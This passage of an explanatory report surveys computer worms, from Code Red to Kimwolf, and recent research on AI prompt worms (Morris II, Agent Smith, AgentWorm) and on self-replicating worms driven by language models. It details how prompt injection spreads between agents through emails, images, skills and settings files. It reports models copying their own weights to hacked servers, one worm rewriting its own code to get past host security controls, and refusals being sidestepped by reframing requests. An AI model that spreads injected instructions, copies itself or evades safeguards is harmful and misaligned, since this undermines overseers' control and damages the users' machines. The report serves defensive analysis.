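| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 servers | 14 hours | Yes, for a month | A date in its own code |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 servers | 10 minutes | Yes, for six months | Blocking one kind of traffic |
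| Conficker, 2008 | About 10 million computers | Months | Yes, for four weeks | Blocked addresses and its owners' caution |
| Mirai, 2016 | About 600,000 devices | 65,000 in 20 hours | Only if owners could change the password | Arrests and clean-up, in part |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 230,000 computers | 7 hours | Yes, for two months | A web address |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About 670,000 computers | Hours | Yes, for three months | No route to new networks |
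| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Almost 500 packages | 3 days | No single fix | Deleted packages, cancelled credentials |
| Kimwolf, 2025 | About 2 million devices | Months | Not for many boxes | Attacks on its servers, in part |

All five worms in the table that attacked Microsoft software from 2001 to 2017 used flaws that Microsoft had already patched. They spread because owners had not installed the patches, and most could not keep spreading once owners did. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a typical patch. Halstead and Righetti think that 90 percent of users of common software now do so within two weeks to three months, which leaves a worm of this kind fewer vulnerable computers and less time to infect them.

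This brittleness comes from having a single route. NotPetya had two ways to move within a network, so a company that had patched most of its machines was still not safe. An adaptive worm would have many more.

A worm is also easier to stop when somebody has the authority to close the route it spreads through. Microsoft can update hundreds of millions of computers and npm can delete a package, but no one can repair two million off-brand television boxes. For that reason, Mirai and Kimwolf have been the hardest to eliminate, even though neither was especially sophisticated.

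### What the record leaves out

Johansmeyer's list of 17 worms includes only those with a significant number of corporate victims and a public claim of more than $800 million in damage. It leaves out Morris, Mirai, Shai-Hulud and Kimwolf, as well as the many worms that infected a few hundred machines and died, most of which are unknown outside security companies. Anyone who judges from the famous cases will overestimate how far a new worm is likely to spread.

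Damage claims are biased too. Johansmeyer's sources put the cost of SoBig, a 2003 email worm, at $65 billion. Figures presented at a single congressional hearing that year ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the largest early estimates came from Mi2g, a security consultancy that kept its method secret and had an incentive to attract attention. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

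They nevertheless use the list as weak evidence that major worms became rarer, because they see no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time. But figures in their own appendix suggest that it did. Annual damage grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003 according to Mi2g, but only 1.6-fold according to a survey of American organisations. If the exaggeration was growing that quickly, worms from 2003 would have passed the $800 million mark much more easily than worms from 1999, and perhaps more easily than later ones. The list therefore gives less support for a decline than it seems to, though the decline is probably real, because infection counts and the history of Windows security both point to it.

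The record also misses some incidents, because companies often keep intrusions quiet and a worm built for spying succeeds only if nobody reports it. Stuxnet was active for about a year before anyone outside the operation identified it.

The record has the least evidence about the worms that matter most for a catastrophe, those that destroy data. Only four of the 17 did so, and only two of those, WannaCry and NotPetya, came after 2001. These two were released within seven weeks of each other and used the same stolen exploit, so they are closer to one event than to two. Their toll was low partly because of luck and their creators' choices, which may not limit the damage from a future worm.

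## Experiments with prompts that copy themselves between AI assistants

A prompt worm can spread when an AI assistant simply reads it, whereas earlier worms were programs that a computer had to run. Researchers have built several prompt worms since 2024, all in test networks.

### How a message becomes a command

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the email that the assistant has just opened as one stream of text, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from material to work on. If the email contains an instruction, the model may carry it out, which is called *prompt injection*. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes the indirect kind, in which an attacker hides the instruction in a file and waits for a user to ask for a summary, without ever having to contact the assistant.

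Developers train models to rank their own instructions above outside text. That helps, but *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites studies in which models still gave too much weight to whatever text came last, especially if it was worded like a request from the user.

An ordinary injection ends with the assistant that reads it. A worm also needs the model's output to contain the malicious text again, and that output has to reach another assistant. If G is the model and x is the malicious text, the attacker wants

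G(w + x + y) = payload + x

where w and y are the harmless text around it. Like the description in von Neumann's machine, x is both followed and copied, but here the copier is a language model, which may paraphrase or refuse.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, presented the first worm of this kind and named it Morris II after the worm of 1988. (Stav Cohen is not the Cohen who proved that perfect virus detection is impossible.) They tested it on an email assistant they had written themselves. The assistant used *retrieval-augmented generation*, meaning that before drafting a reply, it searched the user's old mail for relevant messages and showed them to the model.

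The attacker sends one email, and the assistant stores it with the user's other mail. Later a colleague writes, and the assistant's search retrieves the attacker's email as relevant. The model follows the hidden instructions in it and drafts a reply that contains contact details from the user's other mail and a copy of the malicious text. The colleague's assistant stores the reply and is infected too. The worm has no control over who receives it and doesn't send the details to the attacker, so the harm in this version is mostly embarrassment. Nobody has to click on anything, but a user who reads the draft before sending it would see the stolen details.

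In another version, the malicious text was inside an image, and the assistant forwarded it immediately. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024) quotes Nassi as saying that any kind of image could carry the text, including spam and propaganda.

The first test of the worm's text version ran GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on 50 emails from one researcher's account. When the search passed 5 to 10 old emails to the model, both models copied the worm perfectly, but the search found the infected email only 5 to 10 percent of the time. When it passed 35 or more, it usually found the infected email, but Gemini then copied the worm at most 30 percent of the time. Gemini spread the worm fastest with 20 to 30 emails, infecting one new person for every two to five emails received.

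In a January 2025 revision of their paper, Cohen and colleagues used emails from 20 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. They planted the worm in each employee's mailbox of 100 emails and had Gemini 1.5 Flash draft replies. When they gave the model 20 old emails as context, about one in five replies contained both the worm and some stolen data.

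That rate is not very impressive, because a search that returned 20 of about 100 emails at random would include the worm a fifth of the time. In a separate test, the search returned 70 percent of the mailbox, and the worm's most successful opening paragraph got it included 77 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the 70 percent expected by chance. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, 20 random picks would include the worm about once in 500 replies. An attacker could improve those odds by writing about something the victim often discusses, and each infected reply leaves another copy in the sender's mailbox, but the experiment doesn't show how much either would help.

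The security conference version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each infected client infects 20 others within one to three days. At one infection per five emails, infecting 20 clients would take about 100 emails, all to people who use a vulnerable assistant.

Once the search had found the worm, it copied itself more than 90 percent of the time up to the 11th step in simulated chains of 20 employees. Its success rate then fell to between 40 and 80 percent by the 20th step. The rate stayed near 100 percent throughout with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models that are better at following instructions probably copy the worm more reliably.

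Exact copying also makes the worm detectable. Cohen and colleagues built a filter, the Virtual Donkey, that compares each draft with the emails the model has just read and warns the user if they overlap too much. It caught every worm in the main test and raised a false alarm on about one ordinary draft in 66. A company whose assistants write 10,000 drafts a day would get about 150 false alarms, enough that people would learn to ignore them. The researchers did not test the filter against attackers who adapt to it.

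### Agent Smith

Prompt worms can spread without email. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits Lee and Tiwari with the concept of "prompt infection", in which malicious instructions pass between agents that work together. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated such an outbreak with up to a million agents.

Each of the million agents was a copy of LLaVA-1.5, a small open-weight model that can read images, with its own personality and an album of pictures. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and kept the picture. The researchers altered one picture almost invisibly so that agents would tend to choose it and then produce a preset harmful sentence. Nearly all the agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds.

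*Agent Smith* states in its abstract that infecting a single agent is enough. The simulations of 256 agents began that way, but the researchers started the million-agent run with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time. An infected agent asks the question in only half of the rounds, so the infection can grow by at most 50 percent per round on average. Starting from one agent, 31 rounds of such growth would infect fewer than 300,000.

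The outbreak follows the same equation as a worm that is being cleaned up. The infection rate K is β/2, where β is the chance that a carrier passes the picture on when it asks a question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round. The outbreak therefore dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Agents lose the picture when newer ones push it out of the album. In round 16, about half of the agents showed symptoms when albums held two pictures, compared with 78 to 90 percent when they held ten. Gu and colleagues say that how to design a practical defence is still an open question.

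A real attacker might lack some of the researchers' advantages, such as access to the model's parameters, which they used to calculate the changes to the picture. This is normally possible only with open-weight models. Ordinary written injections infected no agents in the same simulation. With subtler changes, the picture sometimes still spread while most of its carriers behaved normally. The agents didn't all need to run the same model, since a picture designed for two different models infected almost all of a population divided equally between them.

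### AgentWorm

OpenClaw is free software that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer and connects it to messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025, and by April 2026 the project counted more than 40,000 active copies. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), the agent typically has the same privileges as the computer's owner. By default, its main session also runs outside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off area from which a program can't change the rest of the machine. Owners can add "skills", packages that anyone can publish on a marketplace. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites Cisco's finding that 26 percent of about 31,000 public agent skills contained at least one vulnerability.

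A worm aimed at OpenClaw, first called ClawWorm and later AgentWorm, followed in March 2026. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it gets an agent to write the malicious instructions into its own settings file, which OpenClaw loads as trusted text at every start. Morris II acts only when a search retrieves it, but an agent infected with AgentWorm runs the attacker's commands whenever it restarts and passes the instructions on in group chats. The worm reaches new agents through a web link, a skill or a direct message.

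The researchers ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer, connected by a simulated chat channel. They carried out 2,250 trials with five language models, and counted a trial as a success only if an agent saved the instructions, ran them after a restart and sent them to others. The worm succeeded in 63 percent of trials overall, from 84 percent with MiniMax-M2.5 to 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, its success rate rose from 54 percent on the first attempt to 78 percent after up to three attempts. Skills were the most effective route, at 82 percent. The researchers had pre-installed skill packages for the test, so this figure may overstate how often an agent would pick one up by itself.

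The experiments also included chains of up to five steps. Worms that spread through skills traveled 4.8 steps on average, and those that spread by direct message traveled 3.0. Each model reworded the direct messages slightly, so orders gradually turned into suggestions. Skills and web pages avoid this because every agent receives the same file.

Zhang and colleagues then projected that the worm would infect about 95 percent of a population of 40,000 agents, even if all of them used the most resistant model. The projection assumes that in each "cycle" an agent meets five others and owners clean 5 percent of infected agents. The researchers call five conservative, but they did not measure it, and an agent that talks only to its owner meets no others. A cycle also has no fixed length, so the projection can't be converted into days. Real group chats also include people, some of whom might question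 an assistant that keeps sending everyone set-up instructions.

The defence tests used four of the models:

| Defence | Trials in which the worm succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Instructions to be generally careful | 55% |
| The same, plus a rule to treat outside text as data | 53% |
| The same, plus a rule against changing settings at a stranger's request | 37% |
| Restricting or disabling system commands | 0% |
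| Sandbox | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the payload from running in every trial, but agents still saved the instructions in 75 percent of trials and passed them on in 70 percent. Only the sandbox stopped the spread, because it discarded the altered settings at the end of each session.

OpenClaw already includes this sandbox, but owners have to turn it on. Zhang and colleagues could read 82 configuration files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and none of them enabled it. People who post their configurations publicly may be less careful than average, so other owners may use it. Security controls can also be a nuisance. One owner complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

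### What limits a prompt worm

No other team appears to have repeated the Morris II or AgentWorm trials, so each success rate comes from a single group's tests. The closest work is *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, which claims a worm that spreads between different agent frameworks without any human action. Zhang and colleagues also adapted their own worm to Hermes Agent, a framework with separate code. It succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials there, compared with 91 percent on OpenClaw by the same route and with the same model. Hermes has a scanner that blocked the original worm every time, so the researchers had to rewrite the worm to get past it. These results make it unlikely that the worm depends on a bug in one product, but they also show that a framework's design can make it harder for a worm to succeed.

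A prompt worm spreads only through AI assistants, so unlike the worm built by Guan and colleagues, it can't break into machines that have no assistant. This limits its reach. There are forty thousand copies of OpenClaw, compared with two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet. But if an assistant can run commands, a prompt worm can still do the kinds of damage that ordinary malware does.

An email provider that runs all its users' assistants could also install a filter like the Virtual Donkey on all of them at once. OpenClaw's developers could turn on the sandbox by default, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The team's results, from version 2026.3.12, would not apply to a release with that change. But OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so old copies would stay vulnerable until the users updated them, the same problem that let Mirai persist.

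In 2024, MediaPost quoted the Morris II researchers' prediction that such worms would appear in real products "in the next few years". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews evidence up to 5 August 2026 and still treats Morris II as a demonstration that the attack is feasible, not as a worm anyone has seen on public email.

Matsuoka also shows why testing one kind of assistant at a time could be misleading. Suppose each infected email assistant infects an average of 0.6 other email assistants and 0.5 coding agents, and each infected coding agent infects an average of 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email assistants. The worm would die out among either kind alone, but when both are present, each infection causes an average of 1.1 more, so the worm keeps spreading. Matsuoka's own example also uses invented numbers and has a combined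 figure of 1.092. In that example, isolating the agents from outside messages and preventing malicious instructions from persisting reduces the figure to 0.381.

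## Experiments with worms that run on a language model

A prompt worm can spread only to computers where an AI assistant is already reading messages. In 2026 three research groups published experiments on worms that break into ordinary computers, as Code Red and WannaCry did, but use a language model to work out how. Guan and colleagues released one into a simulated company network. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether a model could break into a server and start a working copy there. Anthropic tested how much of this work small models could do on cheap household hardware.

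### Earlier tests of self-copying

Before then, researchers had mostly tested the component skills one at a time. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which has 86 tasks in 20 families and covers four abilities: getting computing power, stealing a model's weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. Leading models did well at getting computing power, for example by ordering it on cloud companies' websites. But they struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines, and AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat.

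Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 task families. A pass required only one success in ten tries, so this result can make the model look closer to a complete replicator than it was. A model that succeeded at a task in 7 percent of single tries would pass it about half the time.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a model with 32 billion parameters copied itself to another machine in 70 percent of trials. The researchers had given the model direct access to that machine, so it didn't have to break in.

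According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, models' success rate on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in the two years to December 2025. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

Over roughly the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI gave self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI no longer makes a model's release depend on it, and that in 2026 Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards.

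### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues built a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and smart devices. They planted at least one weakness in each, such as a factory-set password or the flaw that WannaCry used. In each of 15 runs, they started a single copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days. The worm had no map of the network and no list of the weaknesses.

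The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Models of this size lose track of long tasks and often write faulty code. The researchers compensated with software that divided an attack into stages, kept notes and supplied reference material when the model needed it.

On average, the worm identified the flaws on 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent was seven generations. Guan and colleagues report that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network and infected 61.8 percent, but only the second figure is a share of all 33 machines. The first is a share of the 31.3 machines whose flaws the worm had identified. The worm exploited 70 percent of the whole network, and the error makes little difference to the conclusion.

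The worm succeeded in 44 percent of its individual attempts to take over a machine. In two thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable approach but wrote code that didn't work. In another quarter, it looked for the right kind of flaw in the wrong place. The success rate averaged across machines was higher, at a little over half, because the worm made more attempts on the hard machines.

Repeated attempts made up for some of this, since one copy could try again where another had failed. But if every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, four attempts would capture a machine 90 percent of the time, and the worm captured only 70 percent of the machines in a week. This model therefore probably couldn't capture some machines however often it tried. It had particular trouble with Windows commands and web applications.

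The model was also bad at installing copies of the worm, so the researchers wrote tools to package and launch it. With these tools, the model installed working copies on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over. In von Neumann's terms, the copier was mostly conventional software, and the language model handled errors.

Three extra machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The researchers gave the worm access to public information about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three machines, the information included instructions for exploiting the flaw, so the test doesn't show that the worm could discover a flaw by itself. The result is still worrying because a worm that could use a flaw within days of its publication would find far more unpatched machines than WannaCry and NotPetya did.

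In the main runs, all the worm's copies used a shared pool of GPUs instead of running the model on the machines they had captured, because the team had only 30 GPUs. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed its model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues therefore have evidence for each part of the cycle, but the week-long runs don't show a worm relying entirely on stolen computing power. They acknowledge that a real worm might spread more slowly, since it could start with a single GPU and have to wait for it.

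The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, rather than doubling repeatedly as the logistic model predicts, and then levelled off. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would be exponential in a large network.

Several times after a failed attempt, the worm rewrote its own code without being told to, sometimes to get past security controls on its host machine. The researchers concluded that they couldn't rely on any safeguard inside the virtual machines, so they put the containment in the software layer underneath. They also checked every infection independently, because a worm that can edit its own program can also produce false logs.

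Guan and colleagues emphasise that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, since the victims supply the hardware and electricity. This was also true of Slammer. The worm is new in that it tailors its attack to each machine, which used to take an expert's time and so was worth doing only against valuable targets.

### Palisade's copying test

Air and colleagues at Palisade set a narrower task but left more of the copying to the model. Most runs used two simulated machines on one server. One ran an AI agent, and the other ran a small web application with a single, simple flaw. The agent had to break in, find a login for the machine, copy over a language model and the software that operates it, and start the copy. The team counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests.

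The Qwen models, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The results for Claude and GPT therefore measure how well they can install a model on a hacked machine, which is only part of self-replication.

| Model | What it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
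|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 16% | 14% |
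| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% | 72% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense if the aim is to measure ability, because attackers can get around them. The Qwen models often refused a plain request to break into a server but complied when the researchers presented it as a hacking competition or a safety test. Owners of an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works."

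Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a commentator, Casanova-Mazet, who considers the trend the new part. The share of runs in which Anthropic's models produced a working copy rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year. Much of that rise came from improvement at installing software, and relatively little from improvement at hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 of its runs, but only six ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, but it produced 29 working copies in 36 runs.

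This makes the trend less alarming as evidence about hacking, since the targets were easy enough for the older model. But it is not very reassuring about replication, because installing and repairing software is ordinary paid work for AI agents, and companies have good reason to keep making them better at it.

Air and colleagues also say that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, since both scored 33 percent. With so few runs, either model's true rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 50 percent. The tasks also differed, since GPT-5.4 had to move about 119 gigabytes of weights, while the Qwen model moved its own smaller files and had a second agent to help.

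To test whether copies could make further copies, the researchers saved the state of a captured machine and used it to attack another machine with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19 percent of attempts at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third, again excluding refusals. If each copy had one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps. At the later steps, the copies almost always broke in, and their most common failure was not starting the second agent that was supposed to do the copying.

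In one demonstration, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, copied itself there and passed on the instruction. The copies did the same in Finland and then India. Each target had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened. This one completed chain shows that the process can work over the real internet, but not how often it would. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the next target was always at the same known address.

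Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as saying that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiment doesn't establish that, because every copy needed a machine with a data-centre GPU. The paper says that finding such machines that are reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

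### Anthropic's household devices

That bottleneck would matter much less if a worm could run on household devices. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, published several experiments on this question on 12 October 2026. They ran Gemma4-26B, a 26-billion-parameter model, on 15 television boxes at 0.39 tokens per second, which showed that such devices can host a model at all.

The researchers then tested whether a small model could install a language model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types, ranging from small developer boards and Macs to specialised data-centre chips. The model ran at normal speed in these tests. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimates that the same work would take Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours at the speed of the television boxes, and Gemma4-26B 71 to 150 hours.

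Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that spreading to another host would take one to two days, but that figure applies only to the smaller model. By the same estimates, Gemma4-26B would need three to six days for setup alone.

For the third experiment, Anthropic built a sealed network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud and placed an AI worm on one of them. GLM-5.2 spread through the whole network in four of five trials and reached seven devices in the other. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, stronger models could also do this. Tom's Hardware reports that the other open-weight models needed GLM-5.2 to direct them. They could ask a larger model for help but did not use this option well.

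The experiment was much easier for the worm than a real outbreak would be, partly because the devices had no passwords and it hardly had to break in. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes the results as a best case for the worm and says the researchers acknowledged making it easy to break in.

GLM-5.2 also never copied itself. It is far too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each one. If someone had switched off that server, eight devices would still have been running Llama, which could not have continued the spread. The experiment shows that a large model can direct the spread of a small one, but it does not show that a small model can spread by itself.

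### Notes for the next copy

Anthropic also let copies of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for their successors. The first generation successfully set up a model 45 percent of the time. By the fifth generation, which could read its predecessors' notes, the rate was as high as 84 percent, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*.

This is a much faster way to adapt than the random mutations in Tierra. The model's weights stayed the same, but a copy could pass on what it had learned. However, the experiment tested only the set-up stage, which involves similar problems on similar machines. A note about how to get a model running on one television box should be useful on other boxes of the same kind, but it would help much less with breaking into a different product.

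Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to change its behaviour as thoroughly as some existing malware does. That standard seems too strict, since the Toronto worm changed its tactics, and even its own code, without retraining. But Bailey is right that none of the three teams showed a worm improving the model itself.

### Too large to fit

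The main obstacle to a worm on household devices is memory. The television boxes had four gigabytes each, a lot for such cheap products, but GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, which would fill at least 250 boxes. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter, which usually makes a model somewhat worse, would still leave 372 gigabytes. That would fill 93 boxes and leave no room for their own software. The worm would need to capture at least that many boxes to make a second copy, and they would have to exchange data over home internet connections to produce each word.

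Smaller models fit but can't reliably finish the sequence, and for this reason Tom's Hardware concludes that the threat isn't practical at present.

Anthropic expects the gap to close. Zhou and Freeman looked at how quickly small models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. If that pace continues, models with up to 30 billion parameters will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Digital Trends quotes Anthropic as saying that small worms carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". Some news reports treated these two stages as one. Even if a small model reached GLM-5.2's score in December, it would only match a model that passed a test without passwords.

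When Anthropic published the projection, its deadline was eleven weeks away and no small model had completed the company's test without help. Canal told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027, but thought Anthropic might have better information.

A general index could be a poor guide to a task like this, because the whole task fails if any step fails. A modest improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden jump in the overall success rate. In Palisade's test, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded a third of the time. Claude's success rate rose from 16 to 81 percent between releases three months apart. The projection could easily be wrong by a year in either direction.

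Whether small models can copy themselves also depends on the test. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under Anthropic's limit of 30 billion parameters, had already broken into servers and copied itself in Palisade's experiments in May. But those servers had data-centre GPUs, and the agent had the location of its one target. Small models can already copy themselves if the new machine is powerful enough, but nobody has shown one completing the cycle on a television box.

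A worm can get around the size problem in several ways. The Toronto worm put its model only on machines with GPUs, and the other machines sent their queries to those. Zhou and Freeman point out that not every infected device would need a model, and that a worm could look for better hardware. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine work and calls a model only when something unexpected happens. This seems the most plausible design, because most steps in spreading from one television box to an identical one don't require intelligence.

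All of these designs make powerful machines more important. According to Tom's Hardware, a botnet as large as Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B, but their combined computing power would only match that of about 40 data-centre GPUs. Servers often hold eight such GPUs, so a worm could get about as much computing power by capturing five servers. An attacker who wanted an intelligent worm would do better to look for badly secured servers, and might use the botnet's boxes mainly to relay traffic.

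It is uncertain how many of those servers a worm could reach. Guan and colleagues note that manufacturers have shipped millions of GPUs in the classes used in their study. But Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have a suitable GPU, and data centres are usually better secured than homes. Price is not much of a barrier for the person launching the worm, since renting a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs one or two dollars an hour.

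### How realistic were the tests?

Each team made some stages of the process easy so that it could study others.

| | Toronto | Palisade | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | The worm searched a network of 33 machines | Researchers supplied the address | The worm searched a network of eight devices |
| Breaking in | Planted flaws of many kinds | One simple flaw per target | No password |
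| What reached the new machine | The worm's software, with the model tested separately | The whole model and its software | A smaller model than the one in charge |
| Where the controlling model ran | On a shared pool of GPUs | On captured machines, for Qwen | On a separate server |
| Active defenders | None | None | None |

Guan and colleagues reply that they designed their network only to test whether a model could reason its way into unfamiliar machines. They say that the simplifications limit how mature their worm is, but not the kind of threat it represents. This defence is fair, because worms have always found enough badly maintained machines to spread, and a network where every machine has a flaw is still a reasonable place to test whether a worm can find and use different flaws.

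Every machine in the Toronto worm's test had a real flaw, but on real networks most machines that a worm tries will have no flaw it can use. The Toronto worm sometimes reported flaws that did not exist and then spent time trying to use them. The experiment couldn't measure how much time the worm would waste this way on secure machines. If nine machines in ten were secure, a worm that took hours to give up on each would spread far more slowly.

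All three worms probably did better in these tests than they would have if someone had been defending against them. Businesses use software that watches for suspicious programs, and administrators can disconnect machines. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so a criminal's version would be harder to detect. Air and colleagues add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while a company typically takes ten days to detect an intruder.

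The comparison with ten days is weaker than it seems, because many intruders move slowly and try to pass as employees. A worm that repeatedly attacks every machine in reach, fails more than half the time and starts a language model wherever it succeeds would give administrators much more to notice. Still, the Toronto runs lasted only seven days, so a company that took ten days to react would already have lost most of its network.

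Critics also argue that a worm should be easy to spot if it sends gigabytes to each victim and then has fifteen devices exchange data for every word the model generates. Anthropic replies that infected devices could download the weights from a public site instead of from each other, as some of Palisade's agents did without being prompted. This would hide the link between one victim and the next, but the downloads would still be large, and the site's operators could block them if they noticed thousands of television boxes requesting the same model.

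Air and colleagues point out that AI work routinely involves moving large models between servers, so a worm's transfers may not stand out. That is true in a data centre, where copying 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but over a home connection of ten megabits per second it would take 26 hours. An internet provider that looked for such transfers could probably find them, though the Mirai clean-up showed that providers have often missed infections that researchers could see.

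The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises complaints that Anthropic's experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that nothing replicated itself. All three accurately describe the test with eight devices. Bailey told Engadget that a real AI botnet might behave more like a *dropper*, a small program that gets onto a device and then fetches other software. It would put a small coordinating program on each device and take instructions from elsewhere in the network. His complaint applies much less to the Palisade study, where a Qwen model copied its complete weights to a new machine and the copy then made another.

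Some critics question Anthropic's motives as well as its methods. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026). He didn't think running a small model on cheap televisions amounted to a security crisis. Anthropic published the work around the time it filed to go public, and it profits from a reputation for building powerful and carefully tested AI. Canal thinks worry about reckless competitors is the more likely motive.

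A commercial motive can't explain all the evidence, since most of the Toronto team are academics and their worm did more than Anthropic's. But it is a good reason to want independent checks. Palisade has published its code and records, so other researchers can repeat its tests. Guan and colleagues have withheld their code and records, and the name of the model they used, to avoid helping criminals, but they are arranging for vetted researchers to apply for access.

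Other outside experts were more concerned than Martin, but not confident that an outbreak was coming. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver told the same reporters he found it worrying that an AI could improvise ways into devices, even under controlled conditions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, read the post as more of a hypothetical than a prediction, and said of the likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

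Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told the news agency AFP that Anthropic's findings were unsurprising and in line with other recent work, according to an AFP report carried by ETV Bharat. He considers people who use AI to improve their hacking a bigger threat currently than AI systems that spread by themselves, and said that attacks by such people were already happening at scale.

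## AI in real attacks and escapes, 2025 and 2026

No AI worm appears to have spread outside a laboratory by late November 2026. Kumari's *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks* quotes Jaydeep Singh, who manages the security company Kaspersky's business in India, as saying in mid-October that "we have not yet seen a fully autonomous AI worm spreading across real networks." Google, the FBI and Microsoft published findings on AI attacks in November. News coverage of those findings would have led with an AI worm if they had included one, but none of it mentions one.

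Attackers have software that can carry out long stretches of a break-in unattended. This can be mistaken for self-sustaining spread, which would continue even if someone switched off the attacker's own computers. Code Red would have kept spreading in that case, because every infected server scanned for others to infect.

### Malware that queries a model

In 2025 Google found malware that used a language model while running, the first it had seen. It named the two families PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. They used a model to write scripts or disguise their code, instead of carrying everything they needed as older malware did.

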